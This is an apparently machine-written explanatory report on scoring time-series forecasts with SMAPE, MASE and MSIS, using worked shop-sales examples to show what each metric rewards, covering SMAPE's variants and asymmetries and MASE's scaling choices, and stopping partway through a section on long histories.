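# Scoring forecasts with SMAPE, MASE and MSIS: what each metric rewards and when they disagree

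## What is being scored: points, intervals and distributions

SMAPE, MASE and MSIS measure how far forecasts fell from what later happened. SMAPE (symmetric mean absolute percentage error) and MASE (mean absolute scaled error) score forecasts that are a single number, while MSIS (mean scaled interval score) scores forecasts that give a range. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The M4 competition, which compared forecasting methods on 100,000 series in 2018, used all three, and many published rankings are still based on them or close relatives.

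This report covers forecasts of time series, which are sequences of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a country's quarterly output or the hourly load on a power grid. The invented example below gives a shop's monthly sales in units.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 76 | 74 | 85 | 90 | 97 | 103 | 108 | 104 | 95 | 91 | 99 | 124 |
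| Year 2 | 82 | 78 | 90 | 95 | 101 | 108 | 112 | 109 | 98 | 94 | 103 | 130 |
| Year 3 | 88 | 80 | 97 | | | | | | | | | |

Suppose the shop's owner makes a forecast at the end of December in year 2. That December is the forecast origin, the last point the owner knows. The owner wants to forecast the next three months, so the horizon, h, is 3. The 24 values from years 1 and 2 are the in-sample data, and the three values from year 3, which the owner must not see when forecasting, are the test data.

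The simplest forecast repeats the last observed value. This naive forecast gives 130 for each of the three months and misses by 42, 50 and 33 units, or 41.7 on average. The errors are large because 130 is the value for December, the shop's peak. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. It gives 82, 78 and 90, and misses by 6, 2 and 7 units, or 5 on average.

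Naive forecasts are crude but often hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise centred on zero, no method can beat the naive forecast except by luck. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) lists stock prices, wind power and wind speed among the series that come close to random walks. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a finding by Morlidge that half of the forecasts across several businesses failed to improve on the naive one. A naive forecast is therefore a sensible benchmark, and the formulas for MASE and MSIS both include one.

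Three errors from one winter are weak evidence about a method. A forecaster with more data can use a rolling origin, forecasting from December, then from January, and so on, to collect errors from many starting points. A fixed origin gives only one starting point per series, so the evidence has to come from many series.

### From a distribution to a number or a range

At the end of December, the most complete forecast anyone can make of January's sales is a predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total. In year 2 the shop sold on average 4.5 more units per month than in the same month of year 1. Adding this to last January's 82 gives about 87. Suppose the owner chooses a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 87 and a standard deviation of 5.

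A point forecast is one number taken from this distribution, and the obvious choice here is 87. A prediction interval uses two quantiles as its endpoints. The 2.5% quantile, the value that sales have a 2.5% chance of falling below, is 77.2, and the 97.5% quantile is 96.8. The central 95% interval therefore runs from 77.2 to 96.8, with a 2.5% chance that sales fall below it and a 2.5% chance that they fall above it. January's actual figure, 88, fell inside the interval.

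Each step loses information. A distribution with a standard deviation of 20 would give the same point forecast of 87, although it describes a far less certain January. The interval would show the difference, running from about 48 to 126, but not how probability is spread between its ends. Intervals calculated by forecasting software also tend to be too narrow. One reason, according to another chapter of the same textbook, *Choice under uncertainty*, is that they often leave out the chance that the forecaster chose the wrong model.

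### Every loss has its own best forecast

Advice to pick "the obvious choice" causes no problem for a bell curve, because the mean and the median are the same. They usually differ when the distribution is skewed, as sales distributions often are.

Suppose a hotel might place a bulk order in January, so the owner considers five totals equally likely: 80, 84, 87, 92 and 157. The median, or middle value, is 87, and the mean is 100. Which one the owner should report depends on how the forecast will be scored.

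| Point forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 87 (median) | 17.0 | 996.6 |
| 100 (mean) | 22.8 | 827.6 |

The median is the best forecast under absolute error, and the mean is the best under squared error. Raising the forecast from 87 to 88 increases the absolute error by one unit for the three outcomes at or below 87 and reduces it by one for the two above, so the expected error rises from 17.0 to 17.2. Lowering the forecast to 86 has the same effect. The best forecast under absolute error depends on how many outcomes lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. If the bulk order were a thousand units larger, the median would stay at 87 while the mean would jump to 300. Squared error penalizes a large miss disproportionately, so the best forecast moves towards the extreme value.

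Absolute error treats a miss of one unit the same in either direction. Pinball loss drops that symmetry. For a chosen level τ between 0 and 1, a forecast x and an outcome y, the loss is

- τ × (y − x) if the outcome lies above the forecast,
- (1 − τ) × (x − y) if it lies below.

The forecast that minimises the expected loss is the τ-quantile. At τ = 0.975, each unit by which sales exceed the forecast costs 0.975 and each unit by which they fall short costs 0.025, a ratio of 39 to 1. It pays to keep raising the forecast until the outcome has a 97.5% chance of lying below it. With the owner's bell curve that point is 96.8. Sales of 100 would then cost 0.975 × 3.2 = 3.12, and sales of 88 would cost 0.025 × 8.8 = 0.22. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median again. (Some software doubles the whole formula so that the two agree exactly. Bosse (2025),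 in *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, gives that version, so it is worth checking before comparing figures from different packages.)

Lopsided costs like these are common outside statistics. *Choice under uncertainty* describes a baker who expects to sell 500 bagels, with a standard deviation of 80. An unsold bagel costs 10 cents, and a missed sale costs $1.40 in profit. The baker's costs are pinball loss in dollars, with τ = 1.40 / 1.50, or about 93%. The right number to bake is therefore about 618, even if 500 is an excellent estimate of the mean.

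In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a very volatile asset and scored four forecasters on them to show how badly things can go when the score and the forecast do not match. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and reports the true mean for each day. The "optimist" always says 5, and the "pessimist" always says 0.05. The fourth forecaster has the statistician's knowledge but changes the forecast to suit each score.

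| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ outcome | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Adapts to the score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

If we exclude the last row, the statistician has the best score only on squared error, despite having all the available information. The pessimist ignores the data and still has a slightly lower absolute error. The statistician reported the mean, but the median, which is less than half the mean in this process, would have scored 0.86 on absolute error. In the third column, errors are divided by the outcomes, many of which are close to zero, so the results can be enormous. The best strategy there is to forecast almost zero, as the adaptable forecaster does with 0.0000000001, and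 be wrong by 100% every time.

Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a point forecast must either announce the scoring function in advance or name the feature of the distribution they want and score it accordingly. If a competition uses several scores and the best forecast differs between them, it should let entrants submit a different number for each.

The same mismatch appears in research on forecasting methods. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that rank methods by mean absolute error after training only the proposed method to minimise absolute error. The competitors were trained on squared error, so they forecast the mean, although the median minimises expected absolute error. The resulting rankings may reflect the training objective more than the methods.

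### Consistent and proper scores

A scoring function assigns a score to a single-number forecast, given the outcome. It is *consistent* for a feature of the distribution, such as the median, if reporting that feature always gives the lowest expected score, whatever the forecaster's distribution. It is *strictly consistent* if no other forecast does equally well. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median, and pinball loss for the quantile at the level it is set to, provided the distribution's tails are light enough for the expected scores to be finite.

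A scoring rule takes a whole predictive distribution and an outcome. Write S(G, y) for the score of a forecaster who reports distribution G when the outcome is y, and suppose the forecaster actually believes F. The rule is *proper* if, for every F and G,

expected S(F, Y) ≤ expected S(G, Y), where Y follows F.

In words, no other report has a better expected score than the honest one. The rule is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a worse expected score. The standard reference, Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), treats higher scores as better, so its inequality is reversed. In most later work, lower scores are better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.

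A sensible-looking scoring rule can easily fail this test. Suppose the owner believes there is a 70% chance that sales will beat last January's, and the score is the absolute gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if they do, 0 if they don't), with lower scores being better. An honest 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while claiming certainty has an expected score of 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. If the gap is squared, the honest forecast has the better expected score, 0.21 against 0.30.

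Gneiting proves that any consistent scoring function becomes a proper scoring rule for distributions when it is used to score the relevant number extracted from each distribution. (Older texts, including Gneiting and Raftery, simply call pinball loss "proper".) A rule built this way is proper but not strictly proper. For example, the two distributions for January are both centred on 87, but one has a standard deviation of 5 and the other 20. Absolute error gives them identical scores whatever the outcome, because it uses only the centre.

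SMAPE and MASE score only one number taken from a probabilistic forecast, so a method can rank first on both without estimating how uncertain its forecasts are. MSIS scores the two quantiles at the ends of the interval, so it does reflect uncertainty, but the rest of the distribution doesn't affect the score.

### Calibration and sharpness

Prediction intervals are judged on calibration and sharpness. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. The first aspect to check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, which should be close to 95% for 95% intervals. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for intervals means how narrow they are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

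One of their simulations shows why calibration alone is too weak a test of a forecast. Each period has its own mean, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome varies around that mean with variance 1. A forecaster who knows the current mean can give 95% intervals 3.9 units wide. Another ignores it and issues the same long-run distribution every period, which gives intervals 5.5 units wide. Both cover 95% of outcomes in the long run, but the first forecaster's intervals are much more useful because they are narrower.

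It would be tempting to conclude that one should check coverage and then pick the narrowest intervals. Gneiting and Raftery tested that idea with 100,000 one-step forecasts of a series whose volatility changes over time. They compared three ways of making 95% intervals, using the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width and forms the core of MSIS. With the sign turned so that lower is better, the results were:

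| How the interval is made | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, given the latest value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Long-run quantiles, ignoring the latest value | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average at 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest intervals did not score best. They shrink to a single point when the series is most volatile, which is when a user most needs a range. Their coverage and average width still look fine because both are averaged over all periods. The interval score reveals the problem because it penalizes misses by their size, and the misses in those volatile periods are large.

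### Averaging over series in different units

A ranking of methods usually covers many series, and averaging raw errors across them can make the ranking depend on the units of measurement. Suppose method A misses the shop's sales by 5 units and a region's electricity demand by 400 megawatt-hours, while method B misses by 10 units and 390 megawatt-hours. The average error is 202.5 for A and 200 for B, so B ranks first. If the electricity is recorded in gigawatt-hours instead, the same forecasts have average errors of 2.70 for A and 5.20 for B, so A ranks first.

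A scale-free metric avoids this because multiplying a series and its forecasts by the same constant does not change the score. Gneiting describes the choice of method for comparing unrelated series as still controversial. SMAPE divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome, and expresses the result as a percentage. MASE divides the mean absolute error by the average error of a naive forecast on the in-sample data, which reflects how hard the series was to predict in the past. MSIS divides the average interval score by that same in-sample error.

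## Computing SMAPE and the forecasts it favours

M4 scored each forecast f of an outcome y by

SMAPE = 200 × |y − f| / (|y| + |f|).

The factor is 200, not 100, because the denominator is the sum of the two sizes instead of their average. A series' score is the mean over its h forecast steps, and a method's score is the mean of its scores over many series. The shop's two naive forecasts score as follows.

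| | Outcome | Seasonal naive | SMAPE | Naive | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 88 | 82 | 7.1 | 130 | 38.5 |
| February | 80 | 78 | 2.5 | 130 | 47.6 |
| March | 97 | 90 | 7.5 | 130 | 29.1 |
| Mean | | | 5.7 | | 38.4 |

SMAPE modifies an older metric, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the outcome alone. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, give two reasons for the change. MAPE becomes unstable when outcomes can be close to zero, and its value changes when forecast and outcome are swapped. A forecast of 100 for an outcome of 150 has an error of 33%, while a forecast of 150 for an outcome of 100 has an error of 50%. SMAPE is 40 in both cases. Under MAPE, if nothing is negative, the error of a low forecast cannot exceed 100%, whereas the error of a high one has no limit. This favours methods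 that forecast low, which is why a forecast of almost zero did so well in Gneiting's simulation.

### Five versions of one formula

In *Errors on percentage errors*, on Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman traces SMAPE to Scott Armstrong, who in 1985 proposed dividing by the average of forecast and outcome. Armstrong called this the "adjusted MAPE". Flores published a version half as large in 1986. In 1993 Spyros Makridakis, who created the M competitions, proposed nearly the same measure as Armstrong under the name "symmetric MAPE", without crediting him. Makridakis and Hibon's 2000 report on the M3 competition kept the new name but went back to Armstrong's formula. In an unpublished 2004 working paper, Chen and Yang took the absolute values of forecast and outcome separately, as M4 later did.

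| Version | Denominator | Outcome 100, forecast 150 | Outcome 10, forecast −15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985), M3 report (2000) | average of y and f | 40 | −1,000 |
| Flores (1986) | sum of y and f | 20 | −500 |
| Makridakis (1993) | average of y and f, without its sign | 40 | 1,000 |
| Chen and Yang (2004), not multiplied by 100 | average of the absolute values | 0.4 | 2 |
| M4 (2018) | average of the absolute values | 40 | 200 |

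The versions differ only in scale when all the numbers are positive, but they can give very different scores when a forecast is negative. Armstrong believed that his measure lay between 0 and 200, and the M3 report gave the range of its version as −200 to 200, but both are unbounded when the forecast and outcome nearly sum to zero. The choice of formula matters for M3 because some of the forecasts were not positive, although all the data were. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 scores with any of the definitions.

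Software packages also define SMAPE differently. Lightning AI's *Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error (SMAPE)* describes a function that ranges from 0 to 2, and permetrics' *SMAPE* lists four variants and warns of "multiple conflicting definitions". The quickest way to find out which scale an unfamiliar package uses is to score a forecast of 150 for an outcome of 100. A result of 40 means the scale is 0 to 200, 20 means 0 to 100, and 0.4 means 0 to 2.

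### Where the asymmetry lies

The word "symmetric" refers to exchanging forecast and outcome. Someone comparing methods has a different question, because the outcome is the same for every method and only the forecasts differ. With the outcome fixed at 100, the scores are:

| Forecast | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 150 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 90 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 900 |
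| SMAPE | 163.6 | 66.7 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 40 | 66.7 | 163.6 |

When the outcome is 100, a forecast that is 50 too low has a SMAPE of 66.7 and one that is 50 too high has a SMAPE of 40, while MAPE treats the two alike. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) pointed this out in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*, as did Anne Koehler in a 2001 commentary on M3. The asymmetry arises because raising the forecast also raises SMAPE's denominator. For an outcome μ and a miss of δ smaller than μ, the score is proportional to δ / (2μ + δ) if the forecast is too high and to δ / (2μ − δ) if it is too low, and the second fraction is always larger.

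SMAPE's name still misleads people. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, a 2023 survey, states that over- and underestimates of the same magnitude contribute equally to SMAPE, but the table shows that they don't. Specialists make mistakes about asymmetry too. Hyndman admits on his blog, Hyndsight, that he and Koehler got the direction of MAPE's asymmetry backwards in their 2006 paper on accuracy measures.

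Hewamalage and colleagues note that a heavier penalty for forecasting too low could be useful where running out of stock costs more than overstocking. But in SMAPE, the ratio of the penalty for forecasting too low to the penalty for forecasting too high depends on the size of the miss, not on what a lost sale costs. The ratio is 1.1 for a miss of 10% and 1.7 for a miss of 50%. Pinball loss lets the user choose the ratio.

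### SMAPE depends only on the ratio

In the table, forecasts of 50 and 200 have the same score, as do 10 and 1,000. For positive values, SMAPE treats a forecast of half the outcome exactly like a forecast of double. To see why, write r for the ratio f / y and divide the top and bottom of the formula by y:

SMAPE / 200 = |r − 1| / (r + 1).

Now let u = ln r, so that r = e^u, and divide the top and bottom by e^(u/2):

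SMAPE / 200 = |e^(u/2) − e^(−u/2)| / (e^(u/2) + e^(−u/2)) = |tanh(½ ln(f / y))|.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Swapping f and y changes the sign of the logarithm, which the absolute value removes, so the score is symmetric in ratios. When both numbers are positive, the score can approach 200 but never reach it.

Close to zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so for small errors SMAPE is about 100 × |ln(f / y)|. A forecast 10% too high scores 9.52, and the approximation gives 9.53. For larger errors the curve flattens, so doubling a perfect forecast adds 66.7 points, while doubling a forecast that is already ten times the outcome adds only 17.3.

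Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen derive the same formula differently in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*. They treat the recorded outcome and the forecast as two imperfect estimates of one unknown value, and look for the smallest relative error that could explain both. For 100 and 150, that error is 20%, because both are 20% away from 125. SMAPE is always twice this figure. The argument gives a reason for the denominator when data are non-negative, but it assumes that the forecaster wants to treat the forecast and the outcome as equals, which they are not when methods are being ranked.

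### Which forecast scores best

If the forecaster's distribution is narrow compared with its level, the best forecast under SMAPE is close to the median. This is because the score is then nearly proportional to the absolute error of the logarithms, which the median minimises, as it does the ordinary absolute error. For the owner's bell curve for January, the best forecast is less than a thousandth of a unit above the median of 87. In the example with the possible hotel order, the expected SMAPE is 15.0 for the median of 87 and 21.2 for the mean of 100.

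The median minimises expected SMAPE exactly, however wide the distribution, when the logarithm of the outcome has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. SMAPE rises with the distance between ln f and ln y. For any distance t, ln y is most likely to fall within t of ln f when ln f is at the centre of the distribution of ln y, which is the logarithm of the median. Any score that rises with this distance therefore has its lowest expected value there. The lognormal distribution, a common model for sales, prices and incomes, meets the condition.

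The result can fail without it. Suppose a product will sell 1, 5 or 9 units, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected SMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 90.7 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 76.2 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 76.7 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 75.4 |

Suppose sales will be 1, 5 or 9, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The median and mean are both 5, and a forecast of 5 has the lowest expected absolute error, but a forecast of 9 has the lowest expected SMAPE. Raising the forecast from 5 to 9 increases SMAPE from 133.3 to 160 if sales are 1, and from zero to 57.1 if sales are 5. It reduces SMAPE from 57.1 to zero if sales are 9. Weighted by the probabilities, the reduction is 22.9 points and the increases total 22.1, so 9 scores slightly better.

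The flattening of the tanh curve also means that the expected score cannot dip to a minimum between two neighbouring possible outcomes, although it can rise and then fall as ln f moves from one to the other. The best forecast is therefore always a value that can occur, which for counts is a whole number. *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (Kolassa, 2026) lists this property among the metric's shortcomings. An expected demand of 2.6 units may be what a planner needs to calculate stock, but a forecaster does better on SMAPE by reporting an integer.

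Kreinovich and colleagues overlook this flattening when they claim that the geometric mean is the best compromise between two values. The geometric mean of 1 and 9 is 3, which gives an average SMAPE of 100 against the two values, while choosing either 1 or 9 gives 80. They correctly use calculus to find a turning point at 3, but the average SMAPE is at a maximum there.

The analysis so far assumes that the forecaster knows the distribution. The bias towards high forecasts is easier to see with real forecasts, which contain noise of their own. Castle and colleagues simulated series of independent normal values with a variance of 1, used the naive forecast, and looked for the constant that would minimise each metric when added to it.

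| Mean of the series | Best addition under SMAPE | Best addition under MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.57 | −1.64 |
| 1 | 0.92 | −0.93 |

SMAPE rewards adding roughly the variance divided by the mean to a naive forecast, so its bias is negligible for a stable series far above zero and serious for a volatile one near it. Adding a little to every naive forecast hardly changes the average absolute error, because about as many errors shrink as grow, but it enlarges the typical denominator. A forecaster who knew the true mean would gain almost nothing by adding to it, because the errors that grew would be those with low outcomes, where the denominator is smallest and each extra unit of error raises SMAPE most. At a mean of 2, MAPE's bias towards low forecasts is almost three times as strong as SMAPE's towards high ones.

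### Zeros, negative values and shifted series

If the outcome is zero, the formula becomes 200 × f / f, so every positive forecast scores 200, whether it is 0.01 or 1,000. If the forecast is also zero, the formula is 0 / 0, which is undefined even though the forecast was perfect. Intermittent series, such as demand for spare parts, consist largely of zeros, so the treatment of 0 / 0 can decide how forecasts rank.

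A part might have a 45% chance of no demand in a month and a 55% chance of demand for 1, 5 or 9 units, in the same proportions as before.

| Forecast | 0 / 0 counts as zero error | 0 / 0 months left out of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 110.0 | 200.0 |
| Always 9 | 131.5 | 131.5 |

If months with zero demand and a zero forecast count as having no error, the forecast with the best SMAPE is zero every month, although the median demand is 1 and the mean is 2.75. More generally, Kolassa points out that SMAPE rewards a zero forecast, which is typically useless, once a series is intermittent enough. Leaving out the 0 / 0 months reverses the ranking of the forecasts, because it removes every month in which the zero forecast was right. Both conventions are in use, so a published SMAPE for intermittent data means little unless readers know which one was used.

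Negative values cause a different failure. In M4's version, a forecast with the wrong sign scores 200 no matter how close it is. If the temperature is 1°C, forecasts of −1°C and −40°C both score 200. The −1°C forecast scores 11.3 when both values are converted to Fahrenheit (a forecast of 30.2°F and an outcome of 33.8°F), and 0.7 when they are converted to kelvins.

SMAPE is scale-free, but it depends on where zero lies as well as on the size of the errors. Converting a series from Celsius to kelvins therefore changes its SMAPE, even though the conversion only adds a constant and leaves the errors the same. Castle and colleagues show how this affects comparisons between series. For independent normal values well above zero, the naive forecast has an expected SMAPE of about 113 times the standard deviation divided by the mean. A series that varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 10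 therefore gives about 11.3, and the same variation around 1,000 gives about 1.1. The errors are the same size in both series, but the series with the lower level counts ten times as much in an average over both.

Such data occur in practice. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) tested a range of metrics on an M3 series, Walt Disney's monthly stock returns and the sales of a lubricant. The returns and the sales both contain exact zeros, and the returns also contain negative values. The version of SMAPE without absolute values in the denominator could be negative. Of the metrics compared, only MASE, which they proposed, was usable for all three series.

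### Patched versions

Most repairs stop the denominator from getting too small. The best known comes from Suilin (2017), who needed it to train a neural network for a competition scored by SMAPE. As *how it works*, the write-up of that entry, explains, the original cannot serve directly as a training loss. For a zero outcome it is a step function, flat at every positive forecast, so it gives the network no indication of which way to move. Suilin's version is

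200 × |y − f| / max(|y| + |f| + 0.1, 0.6).

When the outcome is zero, a forecast of 0.1 now scores 33 instead of 200, a forecast of 0.01 scores 3, and a forecast of 0 scores 0.

Hewamalage and colleagues object that the right threshold depends on the scale of the series. If the outcome is zero and the forecast is 3 units, the patched score is 193.5. If the same sales are recorded in thousands, the forecast becomes 0.003 and the score falls to 1.0. The patched score therefore depends on the units, which using a percentage was meant to avoid. The patch also barely helps with ordinary counts, since a forecast of one unit for a zero outcome still scores 182. The asymmetry remains for values above the threshold, and nobody has worked out which feature of the distribution the patched score rewards.

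*Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) still uses Suilin's denominator because its two datasets contain values close to zero. The paper's formula divides by half the sum of forecast and outcome, but the text then replaces that whole denominator with Suilin's expression, which does not include the half. If the substitution is taken literally, it halves the scores, so a reader could not safely compare them with scores from other papers that use Suilin's denominator.

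In *Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (2025), Smyl, whose method had won the M4 competition, proposed another fix to SMAPE for non-negative series, meant to handle both sparse and large-valued data. The journal *Foresight* published it with a commentary by Kolassa, who called for simulations to establish how any error metric behaves in a variety of situations.

### The case for SMAPE

Because SMAPE has an upper limit of 200, one wild forecast adds at most 200 / n to an average of n scores, whereas it can raise MAPE without limit. NeuroBench's *sMAPE* gives this as an advantage for a benchmark in which models predict a chaotic function. Some predictions diverge to infinity, but a bounded score can still be averaged over several runs. The drawback is that SMAPE barely distinguishes a bad forecast from a catastrophic one, which matters if acting on the catastrophic one would leave a business with far too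 much stock.

The 2026 demand study also defends SMAPE on the grounds that stakeholders find percentages easy to understand. Small scores are easy to read this way, since a score of 5 means a miss of about 5%. Large scores are harder to interpret, and few managers would guess that 66.7 can mean the forecast was double the actual sales.

Kolassa calls SMAPE "either unnecessary or dangerous". It is clearly dangerous for series with zeros or negative values. For strictly positive data, it is harder to call SMAPE unnecessary if the alternative is MAPE, which Hyndman prefers where it makes sense. For a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is 22% below the median, while the median itself has the lowest expected SMAPE. The median also minimises the expected absolute error of the logarithms, |ln(f / y)|, for any distribution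 of positive outcomes, including the one with sales of 1, 5 and 9, but this error has no upper limit.

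## Computing MASE and choosing its scale

To compute Hyndman and Koehler's MASE, one first needs the seasonal period m, the number of steps in one seasonal cycle. It is 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern and 1 for data without seasons. For n in-sample values and h test values:

- The scale is Q = the mean of |y_t − y_(t−m)| over the n − m in-sample values that have a predecessor m steps earlier.
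- MASE = the mean of |y − f| over the h test values, divided by Q.

The shop has 24 in-sample values, so with m = 12 there are twelve differences, one for each month of year 2: 6, 4, 5, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 3, 3, 4 and 6 units. Their mean is 4.5. The last forecast in the table adds those 4.5 units of yearly growth to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Forecast | Absolute errors | Mean | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
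| Naive | 42, 50, 33 | 41.7 | 9.26 |
| Seasonal naive | 6, 2, 7 | 5.0 | 1.11 |
| Seasonal naive + 4.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.48 |

The formula contains only differences, so adding the same constant to the series and its forecasts does not change MASE. Multiplying both by the same nonzero constant does not change it either. A temperature forecast therefore has the same MASE in Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvins.

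### The median is the best forecast

The scale depends only on data from before the forecast origin, so the forecaster cannot change it. Dividing by a fixed positive number does not change which forecast minimizes the expected absolute error, so the best forecast at each step is the median of that step's predictive distribution. This is also true when errors are averaged over many series, however unequal their scales, because each forecast affects only its own error.

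SMAPE lacks this guarantee because the forecast appears in its denominator. Castle and colleagues used simulations to find the best constant to add to a naive forecast. For MASE, the best constant was −0.006 at every mean they tried, which is effectively zero.

Forecasting the median minimises expected MASE, which is a problem for intermittent series. If a series is zero more than half the time and nobody can predict which periods will have demand, the median is zero, so forecasting zero gives the lowest expected MASE. Suppose a spare part sells 10 units in 40% of months, at random, and none in the others. Neighbouring months differ by 10 units 48% of the time, so with a long history and m = 1 the scale is about 4.8.

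| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected MASE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.83 |
| 4 (mean) | 4.8 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 1.25 |

When a part has no demand in most periods, the forecast with the best MASE can be zero, and a planner who followed it would never stock the part. RMSSE (root mean squared scaled error) is a version of MASE that uses squared errors, which makes the mean the best forecast. It divides the mean squared test error by the mean squared in-sample naive error, then takes the square root.

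### A value below 1 does not mean "better than naive"

A seasonal naive forecast can itself have a MASE other than 1. The shop's has a MASE of 1.11, so another method could score 1.05 and still beat it. The mlr-org documentation is therefore wrong in general when it states that a MASE below 1 indicates a forecast better than the naive baseline. Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy* is also wrong in general when it interprets 0.8 as 20% better than the seasonal naive forecast.

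The discrepancy arises because the scale averages past errors made one step ahead (or one season ahead if m is above 1), while the numerator uses test errors from a different period, which may be many steps ahead. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* correctly describes a scaled error below 1 as smaller than the average naive error on the training data.

For a random walk with normal steps, the average absolute error of a naive forecast grows with the square root of the horizon, so it is 2.4 times as large six steps ahead as one step ahead. No forecast does better than the naive one on such a series, so the lowest achievable MASE over a six-step horizon is about 1.8, given a long history.

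The values climb further when the series are growing. Castle and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial series to resemble the yearly data in M4. The average growth rate is about 3% a year but differs between series, and a large shock occurs in about one year in a hundred. Each series has 28 in-sample years, followed by six years to forecast. The Theta method in the table combines half of the series' linear trend with exponential smoothing, a weighted average that favours recent values.

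| MASE at step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.63 | 2.71 | 4.94 | 7.51 | 4.46 |
| Theta | 1.53 | 2.43 | 4.25 | 6.36 | 3.86 |
| Smyl's M4 method | 1.37 | 2.06 | 3.27 | 4.67 | 3.00 |

Smyl's method has errors a third smaller than the naive forecast's, but someone who assumed that the naive forecast scores 1 would conclude that the method is three times worse.

The misreading can also make a bad method look good. If a series moved by 10 units a month in the past but by only 2 during the test, a one-step naive forecast has a MASE of 0.2, and a method with a MASE of 0.8 has four times as much error. Scoring the naive forecast on the same test data and dividing the method's MASE by the naive forecast's avoids the mistake in both cases. For the shop, the ratio is 0.48 / 1.11 = 0.43, so adding the yearly growth removed 57% of the seasonal naive forecast's error.

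### Which seasonal period, and which naive errors

M4 fixed one seasonal period for each sampling frequency.

| M4 series | m | Horizon | In-sample values per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 6 | 13 to 835 |
| Quarterly | 4 | 8 | 16 to 866 |
| Monthly | 12 | 18 | 42 to 2,794 |
| Weekly | 1 | 13 | 80 to 2,597 |
| Daily | 1 | 14 | 93 to 9,919 |
| Hourly | 24 | 48 | 700 to 960 |

M4's values of m are conventions as much as facts about the data. Weekly series can have a yearly pattern, and hourly series often have a weekly one, but M4's scale accounts for neither. Castle and colleagues, who entered the competition, did not learn these values until it had ended.

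Yohou sets m to 1 by default. With m = 1, the shop's scale rises from 4.5 to 9.6 because it includes the jump into each December and the drop out of it. The same seasonal naive forecast's MASE therefore falls from 1.11 to 0.52. Every other method's score on the shop falls by the same factor, so the choice of m cannot change the ranking of methods on a single series. But in an average over many series, the shop's errors count for less than half as much as before.

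tidymodels' yardstick package departs further from the original. Its function receives only the test outcomes and the forecasts, so by default it computes the naive error on the test data. The shop's sales moved by 8 and then 17 units between January and March, which gives a scale of 12.5 with m = 1 and a MASE of 0.40 for the same seasonal naive forecast. Users can supply the in-sample error instead, and they have a good reason to. Once the outcomes affect the scale, errors in a calm test period count more than errors in a turbulent one, and the median is no longer guaranteed to be the best forecast.

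Another choice is the number of steps over which to compute the naive errors. With a one-step scale, distant forecasts dominate the average because their errors are larger. In the simulated yearly series, step six accounts for 28% of the naive forecast's total error and step one for only 6%. Dividing the error at each step by the in-sample naive error for the same number of steps would bring the contributions closer together, but it would require a separate scale for every step and leave fewer past errors to estimate the later ones. Seasonal data have the same issue in a milder form. M4's monthly horizon is 18 months, so for steps 13 to 18 the seasonal naive forecast has to repeat a value from two years earlier, while the scale uses changes over one year.

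### Long histories and growing series

The scale weights every past change equally, however old. A longer history gives a steadier estimate if the changes stay about the same size, but in a growing series it brings in changes from a time when all the numbers were small.

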